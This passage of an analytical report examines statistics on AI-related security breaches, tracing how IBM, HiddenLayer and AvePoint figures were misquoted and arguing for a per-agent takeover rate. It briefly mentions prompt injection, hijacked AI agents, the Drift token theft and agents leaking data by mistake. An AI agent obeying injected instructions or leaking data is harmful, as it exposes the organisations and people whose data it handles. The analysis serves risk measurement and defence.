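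IBM's figures don't prove that exposure rises with adoption. IBM first asked this question in 2025, so there are only two years of data. The figures cover all AI models and applications, including ones that can't take actions. All 602 organisations in the 2026 study had suffered a breach of some kind, so the 20% is a share of breached organisations, not of all organisations using AI. That share can rise even if the number of AI breaches stays the same. For example, if 1,000 firms suffer a breach one year and 130 of those breaches involve AI, the share is 13%. If 650 firms suffer a breach the next year and 130 again involve AI, the share is 20%.

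IBM's data on causes is more useful than the trend. The most common causes were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%), which is consistent with the supplier attacks of 2025 and 2026. Prompt injection was one of the most expensive types of AI incident, with an average loss of $5.89 million, against $4.99 million for breaches overall. The difference may partly reflect which organisations attackers chose, since large companies tend to lose more in any breach.

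The "one in four" in IBM's title is the share of malicious breaches in which attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) applied the figure to all data breaches. It also reported that the average cost of a breach had risen to $6 million from $4.99 million a year earlier. In IBM's study, both figures are for the same year, with $6 million the average for AI-enabled breaches and $4.99 million the average for all breaches.

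### Where "one in eight breaches" came from

HiddenLayer (2026), which sells security software for AI, announced in a March 2026 press release that one in eight reported AI breaches was linked to agentic systems, based on a survey of 250 IT and security leaders. This is probably the source of the widely repeated claim that one in eight of all breaches involves an AI agent. The web page for the full report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), mentions more than 500 security professionals instead. The company may have counted different groups, but neither page explains the difference.

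The claim changed as others repeated it. Business Journal Daily's *AI Security Company Releases 2026 Threat Report* wrote that "1 in 8 companies reported AI breaches are now linked to agentic systems", which reads as a share of companies. Digital Applied's *AI Agent Security* gave the figure as one in eight of all enterprise breaches and credited the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant. HiddenLayer is probably the real source of both this number and the article's statement that unapproved AI is "affecting 76% of organizations", since 76% is also HiddenLayer's figure for organisations that call unapproved AI a problem.

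IBM found that about 20% of breached organisations had an AI breach. If one in eight of those involved an agent, then agents were involved at about 2.5% of breached organisations. That is a fifth of the 12.5% in the popular version, which applies the one-in-eight figure to all breaches. The 2.5% estimate is crude because it combines two surveys, and the true share could be well above or below it.

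A vendor with a broader definition can get a much higher number. AvePoint's *Why Do 88% of Organizations Get Breached by AI Agents?* (2026) reports that 88.4% of organisations had at least one agent-related security breach in 12 months. Data leakage was among the most common types, and an agent can leak data by mistake, without an attacker. AvePoint sells tools for governing data and agents. Its 88.4% figure and the 2.5% estimate can't both describe the same kind of event.

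### The missing denominator

Incident counts can rise for reasons unrelated to risk. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% of organisations didn't know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past year, and 53% admitted not reporting one for fear of a backlash. Suppose 100 agent takeovers happen every year. If firms detect and report 40 of them one year and 60 the next, the count rises by half although the number of takeovers hasn't changed. New disclosure rules or better logs of what agents do could have this effect.

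The definition of an AI breach can also broaden over time. An OAuth token theft that counted as a cloud breach in 2023 might count as an AI breach today if the connected product has a chatbot. The Drift attack would be hard to classify because the attackers used an AI chat agent's tokens but did not attack its AI model.

A rise in the number of incidents recorded in public databases can't establish that exposure is rising. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can contribute to, and the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rely heavily on news reports. Journalists write more about agents when agents are in fashion, and a firm that quietly replaces a stolen access key seldom makes the news. Both databases also include deepfakes, biased software and chatbot mistakes along with security failures. They are still good places to find examples of what can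 go wrong.

To compare exposure with adoption, researchers would need the number of takeovers per agent in use, preferably grouped by how much access the agents have. For example, if there are 50 takeovers among 10,000 agents one year and 80 among 20,000 the next, takeovers have risen by 60% but the risk per agent has fallen from 0.5% to 0.4%. An insurer setting a price for each agent would care about the risk per agent.

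The same rate could help distinguish between the two models of risk. If deployment is driving losses, takeovers should rise roughly in proportion to the number of agents, so the rate per agent should stay fairly steady. If attackers have passed a threshold, the rate should jump even at firms whose agents and permissions haven't changed. Security companies that monitor agents can count them, and insurers can count claims, but no public source yet combines the two counts for the same firms.
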